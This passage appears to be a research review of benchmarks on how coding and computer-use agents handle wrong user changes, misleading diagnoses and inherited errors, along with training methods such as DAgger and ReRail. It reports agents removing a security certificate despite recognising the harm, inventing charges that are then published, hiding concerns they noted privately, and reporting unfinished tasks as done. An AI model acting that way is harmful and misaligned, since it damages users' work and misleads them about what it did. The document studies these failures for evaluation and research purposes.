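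A separate agent running OpenAI's GPT 5.5 then wrote a small change there, of the kind a confident developer with the wrong idea about the bug might make. The changes averaged seven lines, nearly always in one file. The agent could see the official repair, and the researchers used the tests to check three things:

1. The official repair passes on its own.
2. The user's change on its own does not.
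3. The two together still fail.

The third check confirmed that the official repair alone was not enough while the user's change was in place. Of the 192 changes, 150 passed all three checks. The other 42 altered the code so much that the official repair could no longer be applied, but Tan and colleagues kept them. For the remaining 8 tasks, they found no suitable change and sent only messages.

The test inserts the change when the agent opens or edits the affected lines, and a simulated user sends a message written by GPT-4o. The first message asks the agent to build on the change. When the agent returns to those lines, the test inserts the same change again, up to three times in total, and the messages become firmer. By the third, the user tells the agent to stop reverting the code.

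### How much the agents lost

Nine models tried the tasks three times alone and three times with the wrong changes. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with small differences due to rounding:

| Model | Alone | With wrong changes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 |
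| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 |

Coding agents scored an average of 7.7 points lower when the user introduced the error. Except at the very top of the ranking, a model's performance alone was a poor predictor of how well it handled a mistaken user. MiniMax M2.7, for example, fell from third place to eighth.

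GPT 5.5 may have had an advantage because it also wrote the wrong changes and might recognize its own kind of mistake more easily. Claude Opus 4.8, which didn't write them, did about as well.

The two leading models did less well on longer tasks. Tan and colleagues also used 25 tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, where the official repairs run to hundreds of lines. Models lost an average of 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 lost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro but lost 10 and 8 points on DeepSWE. Each model had only 50 runs per condition, so those losses amount to five and four runs.

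### The code did the damage, not the message

Interruption itself is unlikely to be why the agents did worse after the user's wrong changes. Tan and colleagues tested this by having the simulated user make helpful changes instead, each a small step towards the official repair. Across seven models, the average success rate changed by 0.1 points with the helpful changes and fell by 7.2 points with the wrong ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the user made the helpful change once and the wrong one up to three times.

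The agents also gained nothing from a correct head start, possibly because it arrived after they had already worked on those lines.

For four of the models, Tan and colleagues then separated the wrong change from the message about it. These figures come from one run per condition and show the difference in points from working alone:

| Model | Message only | Wrong change only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
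| GPT 5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

All four models did worse when the user silently changed the code, but a user who claimed to have fixed it without changing anything did little harm. Three of the four did slightly worse still when the user announced the change, even though the message told them where to look. The agents therefore needed to reread the file and compare it with the task, since distrusting what users say would not have protected them.

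### Deferring to the user, or repairing badly

Tan and colleagues examined 526 runs in which a model failed a task when given the user's wrong change, though it had solved the same task alone. GPT 5.5 classified the failures, and two separate passes agreed on the main cause 93.9% of the time. In 63.3% of the failures, the user's faulty code was still active at the end. In 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with other incorrect code, and in 11.6% it had repaired only part of the problem.

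MiniMax M2.7 usually deferred to the user. In one task, the web framework Django had a bug that saved a record's new name to the default database even when the record was in another database. The correct fix was to specify the right database in the save command. The simulated user added lines that made the function stop early for every database except the default one. MiniMax wrote the correct fix but left the user's lines above it, so the fix never ran in the cases that needed it. The agent then ran its own check and finished.

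Claude Opus 4.8 revised or removed the user's wrong change in 79.3% of its failures, compared with 18.0% for MiniMax M2.7. Its most common problem, in 37.9% of failures, was replacing the user's change with another wrong one. Opus also had far fewer failures. If a task counts as solved when most runs succeed, the wrong changes made Opus fail 7 tasks it could solve alone and made MiniMax fail 34.

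In another Django task, Opus ignored the user's messages but left the user's code in place. It took the messages for a prompt injection, meaning instructions an attacker has planted in text the agent reads, and wrote the correct repair. The user's code, which by then appeared in the file three times, added an unwanted "delete" box to a blank form. Opus saw the box when it checked its work and assumed it was intended.

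Among the nine models, those that more often revised the user's change lost less. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would be an exact match between the two rankings. This is suggestive at best, because there were only nine models and revision was counted only in failed runs. Better models may both revise more and lose less, in which case telling a weaker model to revise more might not help it.

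In 64 of the 90 runs examined more closely, the agent worked against the user's last change, and 18 of those runs (28%) still failed. In the other 26, the agent kept the change or did nothing decisive about it, and the totals imply that only one succeeded. The agent almost always had to depart from the user's change to succeed, as the researchers had intended when they designed the changes.

The 28% is probably too high for all runs, because Tan and colleagues chose nearly equal numbers of successes and failures. Weighting the sample by the overall success rate gives roughly 18%. Among runs that opposed the user, the successful and unsuccessful ones both had a median of one test after the last change, so more testing did not separate good repairs from bad ones. To reveal the problem, an agent has to test the behaviour that the user's change affects.

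### When the user gives a wrong diagnosis

A user can also mislead an agent without editing the code, by blaming the wrong part of it for a bug. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 538 short Python programs, each with a bug. Each model tried to repair every program with a correct diagnosis, with a wrong one, and with none.

One program identifies which of several shapes appears on a grid. Its check for shape F is missing a line, so the program never looks for shape G. The wrong diagnosis placed the error in the check for shape D. Qwen3-Coder's repaired program passed all 24 tests when the model was given the correct diagnosis, but crashed on all 24 when it was given the wrong one.

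These are the overall results:

| Model | Solved with correct diagnosis | Solved with wrong diagnosis | Solved only with correct | Solved only with wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% | 68 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% | 175 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% | 147 | 16 |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% | 187 | 23 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% | 118 | 34 |

The gap between the first two columns includes both the benefit of a correct diagnosis and the harm of a wrong one. The attempts with no diagnosis help separate the two. Kimi, GLM and Qwen, which are released for anyone to run, did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none.

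Jaiswal and colleagues then showed each model the same wrong diagnoses and asked whether each diagnosis pointed to the real cause. The models overwhelmingly answered no. The researchers conclude that models recognise a wrong instruction and follow it anyway, a behaviour they call "blind obedience".

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers asked only about wrong diagnoses, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would have appeared to catch every error. The question also gave the model a reason to doubt the diagnosis, which the repair task did not. A model may be able to spot the error when asked but not check for it while working, as the agents in the ETH Zurich study did with copied vulnerabilities.

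The diagnoses were also unusually forceful, because their writer had instructions to state the wrong cause with complete certainty and to tell the model what to change. A model that complied might have been treating the diagnosis as an order, and people who think an assistant should follow its user would say it should obey. They might still want it to add a warning, but the tests measured only the code and would have missed one.

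It isn't clear who wrote the diagnoses. Jaiswal and colleagues describe them as human-generated, but their appendix includes prompts for generating them, so a language model may have written them. GPT-5.1 Codex did the writing in a later stage with repeated instructions. A person who misreads a bug might sound less sure than a model or make a more understandable mistake.

The models also had little opportunity to reason. GPT-5.3 Codex ran with low reasoning effort and the other four with none, so the model that resisted best was also the only one allowed to reason before answering. The researchers tried more reasoning on 100 problems and found no improvement. But they capped each answer at 5,000 tokens, and most models reached the cap before writing any code, so the result reflects the cap more than the effect of reasoning.

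In the later stage, GPT-5.1 Codex gave a new wrong diagnosis in each of up to five more rounds, while the model receiving it could also see a failing test. The models were no more likely to stop following the wrong advice in the last round than in the first. When the advice stopped, they failed to repair most of the damaged programs within five further attempts. The models had already failed repeatedly on these programs, so some would have been hard for them even without the wrong advice.

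### Seeing the problem and acting anyway

Agents' reasoning during the task gives better evidence that they recognise a user's error without acting on it. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added misleading suggestions to six existing benchmarks. The suggestions were worded as opinions, such as "I think the issue is in...", so an agent could ignore them without disobeying an instruction.

One benchmark simulates customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. A customer might believe, for example, that upgrading to business class will solve their problem. In 92.1% of these conversations on average, the agent noted the flaw in the customer's idea, or the policy against it, in its private reasoning. But the three Gemini models examined left the disagreement out of their replies in 23% to 34% of those cases. The simulated customers were instructed to accept the agent's guidance if it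 objected, so a one-sentence objection might have been enough to correct them.

This supports the case for flagging, because the agent already had the information the customer needed. A general warning about misleading suggestions cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's relative loss in these conversations from 26.5% to 7.3%.

The same warning hardly helped with code. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.7 Flash's loss was 10.5% without the warning and 9.3% with it. Wrong suggestions without a warning lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 90.0% to 75.5% and GPT 5.5's from 80.5% to 64.0%, although wrong changes in SWE-Touch had barely affected either model.

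Timing may explain part of the difference. In SWE-Touch, the agent had already found the relevant code when the user interfered. In XYEval, the bad advice was there from the start, and agents that failed tended to accept it early. *Poison Valleys* (Skarich, 2026) found a similar pattern in two small Python cases. Moving a misconception from a model's hypothesis into its plan raised failures by 32.2% in one case and 28.9% in the other.

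Wu and colleagues also replaced any suggestions in the original bug reports, so agents may have lost some correct hints. When they told Gemini 3.7 Flash exactly which suggestion to distrust, its loss on these tasks was still 7.9%.

Newer models have the same weakness when a user wrongly blames them. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which someone blamed correct work for a fault it had not caused. The agent could find reasons to keep the work but had no access to the facts needed to settle the matter, so it should have left the work alone and asked for evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax M2.7 in 60.1%.

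In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol found that the certificate had no replacement and acknowledged that removing it would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. In 11.5% of its runs, Opus 5 cited the evidence for keeping work and then damaged that work. Those runs were more than half of the ones in which it did damage.

Simple safeguards greatly reduced damage. When Mao and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 not to undo finished work without new, checkable evidence, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. Blocking destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed lowered it to 11.9%. The block stops the agent before a step that is hard to undo, and it worked even when the agent had already accepted the blame.

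### The cost of standing firm

In all of these comparisons, the user who misled the agent was wrong by design. An agent that undid everything its user typed would score almost as well on SWE-Touch. Undoing the helpful changes wouldn't lower its score either, because the agents solved the tasks equally often without them.

If the score depended on the outdated test in the free-shipping example, an agent that restored the old threshold would pass and one that followed the shop's new policy would fail. SWE-Touch therefore can't measure false corrections, because that would require a benchmark that includes users' deliberate choices. It also gives no credit to an agent that keeps the user's code but warns them about it.

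*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Five recent models made unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling agents to reproduce the bug first reduced these changes, but it also led them to leave the code alone when a bug was only partly fixed.

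Telling an agent to be stubborn has a similar drawback. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) tested agents with both mistaken and valid complaints and found that stubborn agents spoiled correct work less often only because they also rejected good advice. Bui instead has the agent write down its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence before it reads the user's reply. The agent then checks specific objections and asks for details if a complaint is vague.

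In one set of code reviews, Gemini 4.0 Argon spoiled correct work after 8.9% of mistaken complaints when it did not write this record, and after none when it wrote the record before reading the complaint. Writing it afterward helped very little. An agent seems to judge its earlier evidence differently once it has seen the user's objection.

Even this method may make an agent too reluctant to change its answers. On difficult academic questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash abandoned correct answers 20.0% of the time without the record and 6.2% with it. Its final accuracy stayed at 58.8%, which implies that it also corrected fewer of its wrong answers.

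### Real users

The users who misled agents in these experiments were simulated, sometimes clumsily. In one SWE-Touch run, the user's third message criticised the user's own change as if the agent had made it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes an experiment closer to ordinary use, in which novices repaired machine-learning code with an assistant that either affirmed whatever they asked or was less agreeable. It concludes that the agreeable kind misleads novices. But the researchers had planted the errors in the code, so the experiment is about helping users find errors, not about an agent building on errors the user introduced.

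Real coding sessions show how often the SWE-Touch situation could arise. The 59% of sessions in which users changed the code appears to combine two groups that Baumann and colleagues report separately. In 33.9% of sessions, the person and the agent both wrote code that the person kept. In another 25.0%, the person wrote all the kept code and used the agent for other tasks, such as explaining code. The first group matches SWE-Touch better, though the researchers did not label which of the users' changes were mistakes.

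Joint editing may also be getting less common. The share of sessions in which the agent writes more than 99% of the final code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. People who work this way can still be wrong about what the code should do, but their errors will mostly appear in their instructions and diagnoses.

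## Taking over a half-finished task on a computer

A coding agent that doubts a user's change can run the tests, but an agent that takes over a half-finished form or spreadsheet rarely has any, and the program itself checks very little. For example, a loan form may reject letters in the net pay box, but it will accept someone's gross pay there.

### Wrong entries that look valid

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated tax website. An agent had to find the user's wage on the most recent return from an earlier year. From a page listing returns for 2024 and 2023, it opened the one for 2023. People often open old returns, so the website showed no warning, and the agent never went back for the 2024 return. A tax adviser who knew of such an error in a client's return would have to tell the client, but someone would have to notice the error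 first.

An error like this can spread. In another example, a user asked an agent to find every recurring charge in a bank account, write a memo listing the most expensive ones to cancel, and post a self-mocking update about it on a professional networking site. The agent carried one error through three applications:

| Step | Application | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bank website | Reached a page listing seven automatic payments, but opened none of them |
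| 14 | Bank website | Looked only at the investments, then left as if it had found the charges |
| 32 | Word processor | Wrote down four subscriptions with prices, all invented |
| 54 | Word processor | Saved the list as a memo |
| 63 | Networking site | Copied the list into a post |
| 64 | Networking site | Published the post |

The agent had left the bank page 50 steps before the post went out. Screenshots take up a lot of a model's input, so these agents kept only the latest 20, and the bank page was no longer among them. An agent that took over then would see a memo and a post that matched. It could edit the post, but the memo would still be wrong, and the real charges were only in the bank account.

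A person's error can spread in the same way. If someone enters their gross pay in the net pay box, and that figure is copied into a household budget and then into a letter to a landlord, three documents contain the same wrong figure.

### How often agents recover

Hu and colleagues built a test of such takeovers, OS-RecoveryEval, from errors that agents had made on their own. Six agents each tried 184 tasks three times on a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications. When an agent failed a task all three times, the researchers kept its best attempt, which gave them 619 failed runs. Annotators found the decisive error in each run, which was the first step that prevented the task from being completed and that the agent never undid. They repaired any unrelated errors before that step, so each run contained only one error.

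The researchers replayed each run up to the error, or to 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after it, and then gave control back to the same agent. This produced 2,250 takeovers, with fewer at the later stopping points because some runs were too short to reach them. The agent tried each takeover under three conditions. In the first, it had only instructions to continue the task. In the second, it received a notice that an earlier step contained an error. In the third, the notice also gave the step, the application and the type of error. The researchers counted a recovery only if the finished work met every requirement of the task.

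| Agent | Takeovers | Noticed the error unprompted | Recovered unprompted | Recovered knowing an error existed | Recovered knowing where it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 38% | 22% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 33% | 24% | 30% | 41% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 31% | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 28% | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 20% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 20% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |

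Without prompting, the agents noticed the inherited error in 20% to 38% of takeovers. The two strongest agents, neither of which is now its maker's best model, recovered in 22% and 24%. Telling the agents that an error existed raised total recoveries across all six from 102 to 145, and telling them where it was raised the total to 226. This suggests that an agent that suspects an error often can't find it. Repair was difficult too, as even the three strongest agents failed in 58% to 69% of takeovers when they knew the error's location.

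Hu and colleagues also compared kinds of error in the 619 takeovers that began right after an error. The agents recovered unprompted in 48 of these, and 33 of the 48 involved errors of execution, such as a misclick or a typo, which usually show in the next screenshot. They never recovered unprompted from a bad plan, such as one that covered the wrong dates. Telling the agent that there was an error mainly helped with details it had misread, while telling it where the error was mainly helped with bad plans. People's errors of execution are also easier to spot than their errors of planning.

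The distance between the error and its visible effects also mattered. In 1,539 takeovers, the error had passed through at least two applications. Without a hint, agents went back to the application where it began in only 33% of these runs, and in the rest they worked on the visible result. When told that an error existed, they went back in 39% of runs, and when told where it was, they went back in 93%. No run succeeded unless the agent went back, and even then only about one in ten ended in a recovery.

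Recovery also became less likely as more steps passed between the error and the takeover. Across all agents, it fell from 7.8% immediately after the error to 2.0% after 20 steps and to zero in the 180 takeovers after 25 steps. Hu and colleagues link the final drop to the 20-screenshot limit, which had by then removed the faulty step from view. That is plausible, but the strongest agents had very few takeovers at 25 steps, with 2 for GPT 5.5, 7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10 for Kimi-K3. Opus had recovered in 2 of 11 takeovers at 20 steps, and at that rate it would fail all 7 at 25 steps about a quarter of the time by chance.

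The low rates probably reflect task difficulty as well as error detection. The agent had already failed each task three times from the start, so it would probably have failed some even without the inherited error. The test doesn't include a run from the same point with the error removed, which would show how many. Comparisons between agents are also rough, because each was tested on the tasks it had failed. GPT 5.5 failed only 27 tasks, which were probably among the hardest. The grading is imperfect too. In a sample of 245 takeovers, human graders and the grading model each passed 29, but only 22 takeovers passed both gradings.

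The scoring has a larger gap on the choice between correcting an error and flagging it. An agent "noticed" an error if its reasoning mentioned a problem, whether or not it told the user. An agent that found the invented charges, left them in place and reported them would have counted as a failure. Because every takeover contained an error, the test also couldn't count false corrections.

### Noticing, repairing and undoing

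An earlier test, GUI-RobustEval, separates noticing an error from having the skill to repair it. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, built it from failed runs by 12 agents on a common set of desktop tasks. It contains 1,216 takeovers, each starting no more than five steps after the error. Every agent gets the same cases, which makes the comparisons fairer.

GPT 5.1 noticed the error straight after takeover in about 34% of these cases, both when it worked alone and when a smaller model, Jedi, worked out where to click. When it took over one step after the error, it finished the task 16.5% of the time alone and 44.2% of the time with Jedi. Since it noticed errors about equally often in both set-ups, much of what looked like poor recovery was due to inaccurate clicking.

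Success also fell within a few steps of the error. Qwen3-VL-Plus, which noticed 65% of the errors, finished 46.1% of tasks when it took over one step after the error and 33.5% when it took over five steps after. According to Hu and colleagues, the agent can still see the faulty step after gaps this short, so lost screenshots are not the only reason delay hurts. Each further step moves the work farther from where it should be and gives the agent more misleading history to read.

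A third study, *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents can return a computer to an earlier state. The researchers took successful runs, stopped each one partway, had a model disrupt the computer's state, and gave the agent up to ten steps to restore it. Then they replayed the rest of the original actions to see if the task still succeeded. This check catches changes that a screenshot can't show, such as an altered settings file.

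Without an instruction to restore anything, the agents rarely tried, and EvoCUA-32B succeeded less than 1% of the time. When the researchers asked for a restoration and supplied a picture of the target screen, the agents' success rates rose by about 18 percentage points on average. The agents therefore had some ability to undo errors but didn't use it on their own.

A failed restoration can confuse an agent further. In one run, the agent had to change a document's font but ended up on a screen where a terminal window covered the font menu. It acted as if the menu were open and scrolled down to look for Times New Roman. Over whole tasks, adding a restoration step changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 70.3% to 71.8% and EvoCUA-32B's from 54.9% to 51.6%. With two runs each, neither difference is large enough to rely on.

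Undoing a mistake in a half-finished form can also delete the person's correct work. If someone typed a wrong figure in the third box and then twenty correct ones, going back to before the mistake would delete all twenty. The agent has to change the wrong entry and whatever depends on it, which is harder than undoing.

### The inherited errors came from AI agents

All the inherited errors in these three studies came from AI models. In OS-RecoveryEval they were the agent's own, in GUI-RobustEval they came from a pool of agents, and in *Lost in Recovery* a model produced them on purpose. The studies therefore don't measure how often an agent would catch an error in a form a person left half-filled, and the rate could be higher or lower.

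People may make different errors from agents. Almost a quarter of the decisive errors in OS-RecoveryEval were failures to finish properly, such as reporting an incomplete task as done. Someone who hands over a half-filled form hasn't made that error. When Bu and colleagues trained a model on examples of people correcting human errors, its success rate after an error rose from 10.4% to 11.5%. The same number of examples based on agents' errors raised it to 19.5%. This also suggests that the errors differ, though the two sets came from different collections and may have differed in quality too.

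The agents also had more information than a person's form would give them: a written task and a record of the earlier steps, which the tests presented as the agents' own history. On the other hand, an agent might question a stranger's entry more readily than a plan in its own history, or it might defer to the person, as some coding agents did when a simulated user insisted on a faulty change. These tests can't show which effect is larger, and none includes an odd entry that a person made on purpose.

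The one study here that involved real users suggests that in many handovers, the agent should take over less of the task. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent in their everyday computer work for three weeks. When they got stuck partway through a task, they often wanted to know where they were and what they could do next, rather than have the agent take over the whole task. One wanted the agent to ask "before clicking something important."

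The participants also had to take over from the agent. It ran on GPT-5, since superseded, and completed 52.5% of their 1,258 commands. It left another 34% partly done, with about two-thirds of the steps complete on average. When asked to save a document as a PDF, for example, it chose the right format but never pressed Save. The user then had to notice that the file didn't exist, which is hard if the agent has stopped and the screen looks right.

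### Agents that fill in forms

Agents that fill in forms can be very accurate when they have good information. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a system that fills in forms from clinical calls. Reviewers rechecked every field from a random 2.5% of calls in two periods at the end of 2025. They corrected 0.117% of fields in one period and 0.17% in the other, and found at least one error in 0.58% and 0.44% of calls, respectively. In 60% of the calls with an error, the cause was speech recognition or the surrounding software, not the form-filling model.

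Smaller systems do worse. *A Privacy-Preserving Recommender for Filling Web Forms* (2025) tested a model on 164 fields from ten websites. The model, which runs on the user's own computer, filled in 152 correctly, missed 3 and put an unsuitable value in 9, such as text in the wrong language.

Both results measure errors the system introduced. If a caller gives the wrong date of birth and the system records it faithfully, reviewers who compare the form with the call will mark the field as correct. The rates therefore give little idea of what happens when the information is wrong before the agent starts.

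Some agents do ask for missing information. *Fara-1.5* (2026) shows an agent completing a staff feedback form for a user who had given the ratings and permission to submit, but had not answered a required question about what a colleague could do better. The agent interrupted the user once, to ask for this comment, which only the user could supply. It then entered the comment word for word and submitted the form without asking for permission again.

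The same habit wouldn't help with the pay-box error, because a box with the wrong figure looks finished. An empty required box stops the form from going through, which gives the agent an obvious reason to ask. To question a figure that is already filled in, the agent has to check entries it didn't make, which takes time and produces false alarms.

Academic developers of form-filling systems mostly leave that check to people. *FormGym* (2025), a test of agents on paperwork, recommends that a qualified person proofread every form an agent fills in before anyone submits it. *CRAFT* (2026), a system for filling in spreadsheets, also emphasises human verification. Proofreading is sensible for a loan application, but someone with hundreds of forms will probably skim them.

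### Learning a task from a recording

Other tools record a person doing a task once and repeat it later. The idea is older than language models. *EchoPath* (2026) traces it through systems such as Ringer, which turned a demonstration on a web page into a script that could handle changes to the page. In the newest products, a language model writes instructions from the recording and an agent follows them.

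OpenAI added such a feature to its Codex app on 18 June 2026, according to *Record and Replay* (Vaughan, 2026). Anthropic's version for Claude followed in July (Android Authority, *Forget prompts*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* suggests recording jobs such as expense reports and time-off requests.

OpenAI's *Record & Replay* guide explains that Codex turns the recording into a "skill" that lists the inputs the task needs, the steps to follow and a way to verify the result. The user can then ask Codex to refine the skill. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes a similar process, in which Claude reviews the user's screen, clicks, typing and voice, then proposes a skill that the user can read before saving.

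Neither guide explains what happens to an error in the recording. The model might leave it out, ask about it or write it into the skill as a step. OpenAI advises people to choose a task they already know how to complete, and both companies let the user change the result, so the main safeguard is the person who made the error. Codex's check of the result may not catch the error either, because Codex writes that check from the same recording.

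Anthropic also encourages people to talk while they record, for example to explain why they skip a step. The screen often can't show the reason for a deliberate choice. Talking can also expose a mistake, as when someone says "this is my pay before tax" while filling in the net pay box. The figure alone wouldn't reveal that false belief.

Research tools check the replay more closely, but they compare it with the recording. *Syll* (2026) matches the current screen against the demonstration, then moves on, waits or makes a repair. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026), which handles only tasks the user has already shown it, adds its own recovery and validation steps. Checks like Syll's can catch a replay that departs from the demonstration, but they miss errors the person made in the demonstration, because a replay that repeats those errors exactly still matches.

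A recording also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose someone files the same form every week and makes a mistake on 3% of forms. By hand, they would file an average of about 1.6 wrong forms a year. If they record the task once and replay it all year, they have a 97% chance of filing no wrong forms and a 3% chance of filing 52. The average is the same, but the errors in a bad recording are harder to find because every form matches the last.

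Flagging is therefore most valuable before the first replay. Under the invented figures used for the pay box, answering one question takes 5 units of the person's attention, while a year of wrong forms does 5,200 units of harm. It would then be worth asking about any entry with more than about a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Asking matters even more if the person won't be watching later. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes a browser extension that lets users save a recorded workflow as a shortcut and schedule it to run daily, weekly, monthly or annually.

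### What agents confirm before they submit

The last chance to catch an inherited error is usually just before the agent submits the work. Anthropic promises in *Claude in Chrome* that the agent will wait for the user before making a purchase, taking a financial action or doing anything the user can't undo. OpenAI says its ChatGPT agent asks for similar confirmation before high-impact actions and requires the user to supervise it on certain sites. Syll asks for approval before it makes a purchase, sends something to another person or makes a destructive change.

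How often the user gets to check depends on the settings. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions for the extension, Claude asks before every action in manual mode. In automatic mode, which the side panel starts in, each action is reviewed for safety and Claude asks only when necessary. A third mode has neither approvals nor automatic checks.

The agent asks for these confirmations because of the kind of action it is about to take, not because it doubts what the form contains. It may stop for permission before submitting a loan application, but the applicant still has to notice for themselves, among dozens of entries, that the net pay box holds their gross salary. The automatic safety review is unlikely to catch the error either.

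A more useful confirmation would include any concern the agent has and list the entries made before it took over that it could not check. The applicant has already stopped to approve the submission, so reading one more line takes little extra attention.

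## Training and testing the judgment

Developers often train computer-use agents on recordings of tasks that went well. An agent that copies these recordings learns what to do when every earlier step was right. It learns little about what to do with a half-finished form that has a wrong number in it, because the recordings contain few such forms.

### Why good examples don't teach recovery

In the simplest kind of imitation, a learner trains on an expert's situations and actions until it can predict the action from the situation. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this can fail on long tasks. A mistake may put the learner in a situation the expert never reached, where it has no example to copy and is likely to make another mistake.

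Suppose a task has 50 steps and the learner gets 1% of them wrong in situations like the expert's. If it could always recover at once, it would average half a wrong step per task. If every step after its first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 11. In general, imitating an expert can add as many as T²ε wrong steps, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate in the expert's situations, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the number of added wrong steps.

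The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. An expert does the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner tries the task itself and reaches the situations that its own errors lead to.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would take there.
4. The learner trains again on all the examples collected so far.
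5. The developers repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the version that does best on a separate check.

One test of DAgger used a racing game. An expert who always stays on the track doesn't show the learner how to get back onto it. With DAgger, when the learner drifts off, the expert supplies the steering that would bring the car back.

Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds and data, DAgger finds a learner whose extra cost is at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in the situations that the learners reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If there are 50 steps, the error rate is 1% and u is 3, then uTε is 1.5, compared with 25 for the earlier bound. But u is small only if the expert can repair the damage quickly. If an agent has already published an invented list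 of charges, even a perfect expert can't take it back, so u is large and the guarantee is weak.

Researchers have adapted DAgger to language models. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a student model starts a task, then an expert model takes over partway and finishes it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes turns from a student and a teacher, with the teacher supplying the labels, and reports gains for software-engineering agents built on two small models.

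A shadowing assistant also needs examples that start from people's errors, because it will encounter those errors in use. Bu and colleagues found that examples of human errors helped an agent much less than examples of agents' errors, but they were testing recovery from agents' errors. Ross and colleagues' argument predicts that result, and it suggests that examples of human errors might be more helpful than examples of agents' errors for an assistant that takes over from people.

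DAgger needs an expert who knows the right action, so it doesn't solve the harder problem. If the expert sees gross pay in the net pay box and doesn't know whether the applicant has deductions, the expert can't label the form correctly either.

### ReRail: learning from failed runs

Hu and colleagues, whose test of takeovers showed how rarely agents recover, also built a training method called ReRail. It makes examples of recovery in five steps:

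1. The researchers join short computer tasks into longer ones, so that a later task needs a value from an earlier one, and record the right value at each stage. They keep a chain only if its checks catch at least half of the wrong values inserted as a trial.
2. Six agents attempt the chains. Software compares each failed run with the record to find the step where it went wrong.
3. After repairing any earlier, unrelated errors, the software replays the run to the wrong step, or to a point up to 25 steps later.
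4. The model that will receive the training tries to finish the task from there with the help of hints. It first learns which step was wrong, then what evidence contradicts it, and finally which records it affected. It gets up to eight attempts at each level, and if all of them fail, a stronger model gets one.
5. The researchers keep the first attempt that passes the checks and delete the hints.

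Deleting the hints leaves a faulty history followed by a good repair, as if the model had found the error on its own. The method produced 8,577 such examples, 78.4% of them from the model's own attempts.

Hu and colleagues used them to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the weakest agents in their test, and compared the result with several alternatives. The first two columns cover takeovers of the model's own failed runs, without hints. The last covers whole tasks from a clean start:

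| Further training | Noticed the error | Recovered | Solved from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 0.35% | 9.2% |
| Error-free runs only | 22.2% | 0.35% | 13.8% |
| ReRail | 31.9% | 10.33% | 24.5% |
| ReRail with the hints left in | 17.0% | 7.36% | 11.1% |
| ReRail with unchecked task chains | 23.8% | 12.96% | 17.2% |

Training on more error-free examples made the model better at ordinary tasks but no better at recovery. It recovered in 2 of 571 takeovers both before and after this training, compared with 59 after ReRail. This is good evidence for Ross and colleagues' argument, because the two kinds of training used the same amount of text.

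The trained model still failed in about nine out of ten takeovers. Its recovery rate fell from 16.2% right after an error to 5.0% after 15 steps and zero after 20, so training alone did not overcome the loss of old screenshots.

In the last row of the table, the model with unchecked task chains recovered more often than with the full method, even though it noticed fewer errors. Hu and colleagues attribute this to indiscriminate resets. Every takeover in the test contains an error, so a model that redoes earlier work without a reason will sometimes get credit for a recovery. These resets probably also lowered its score from a clean start, where it intervened when nothing was wrong.

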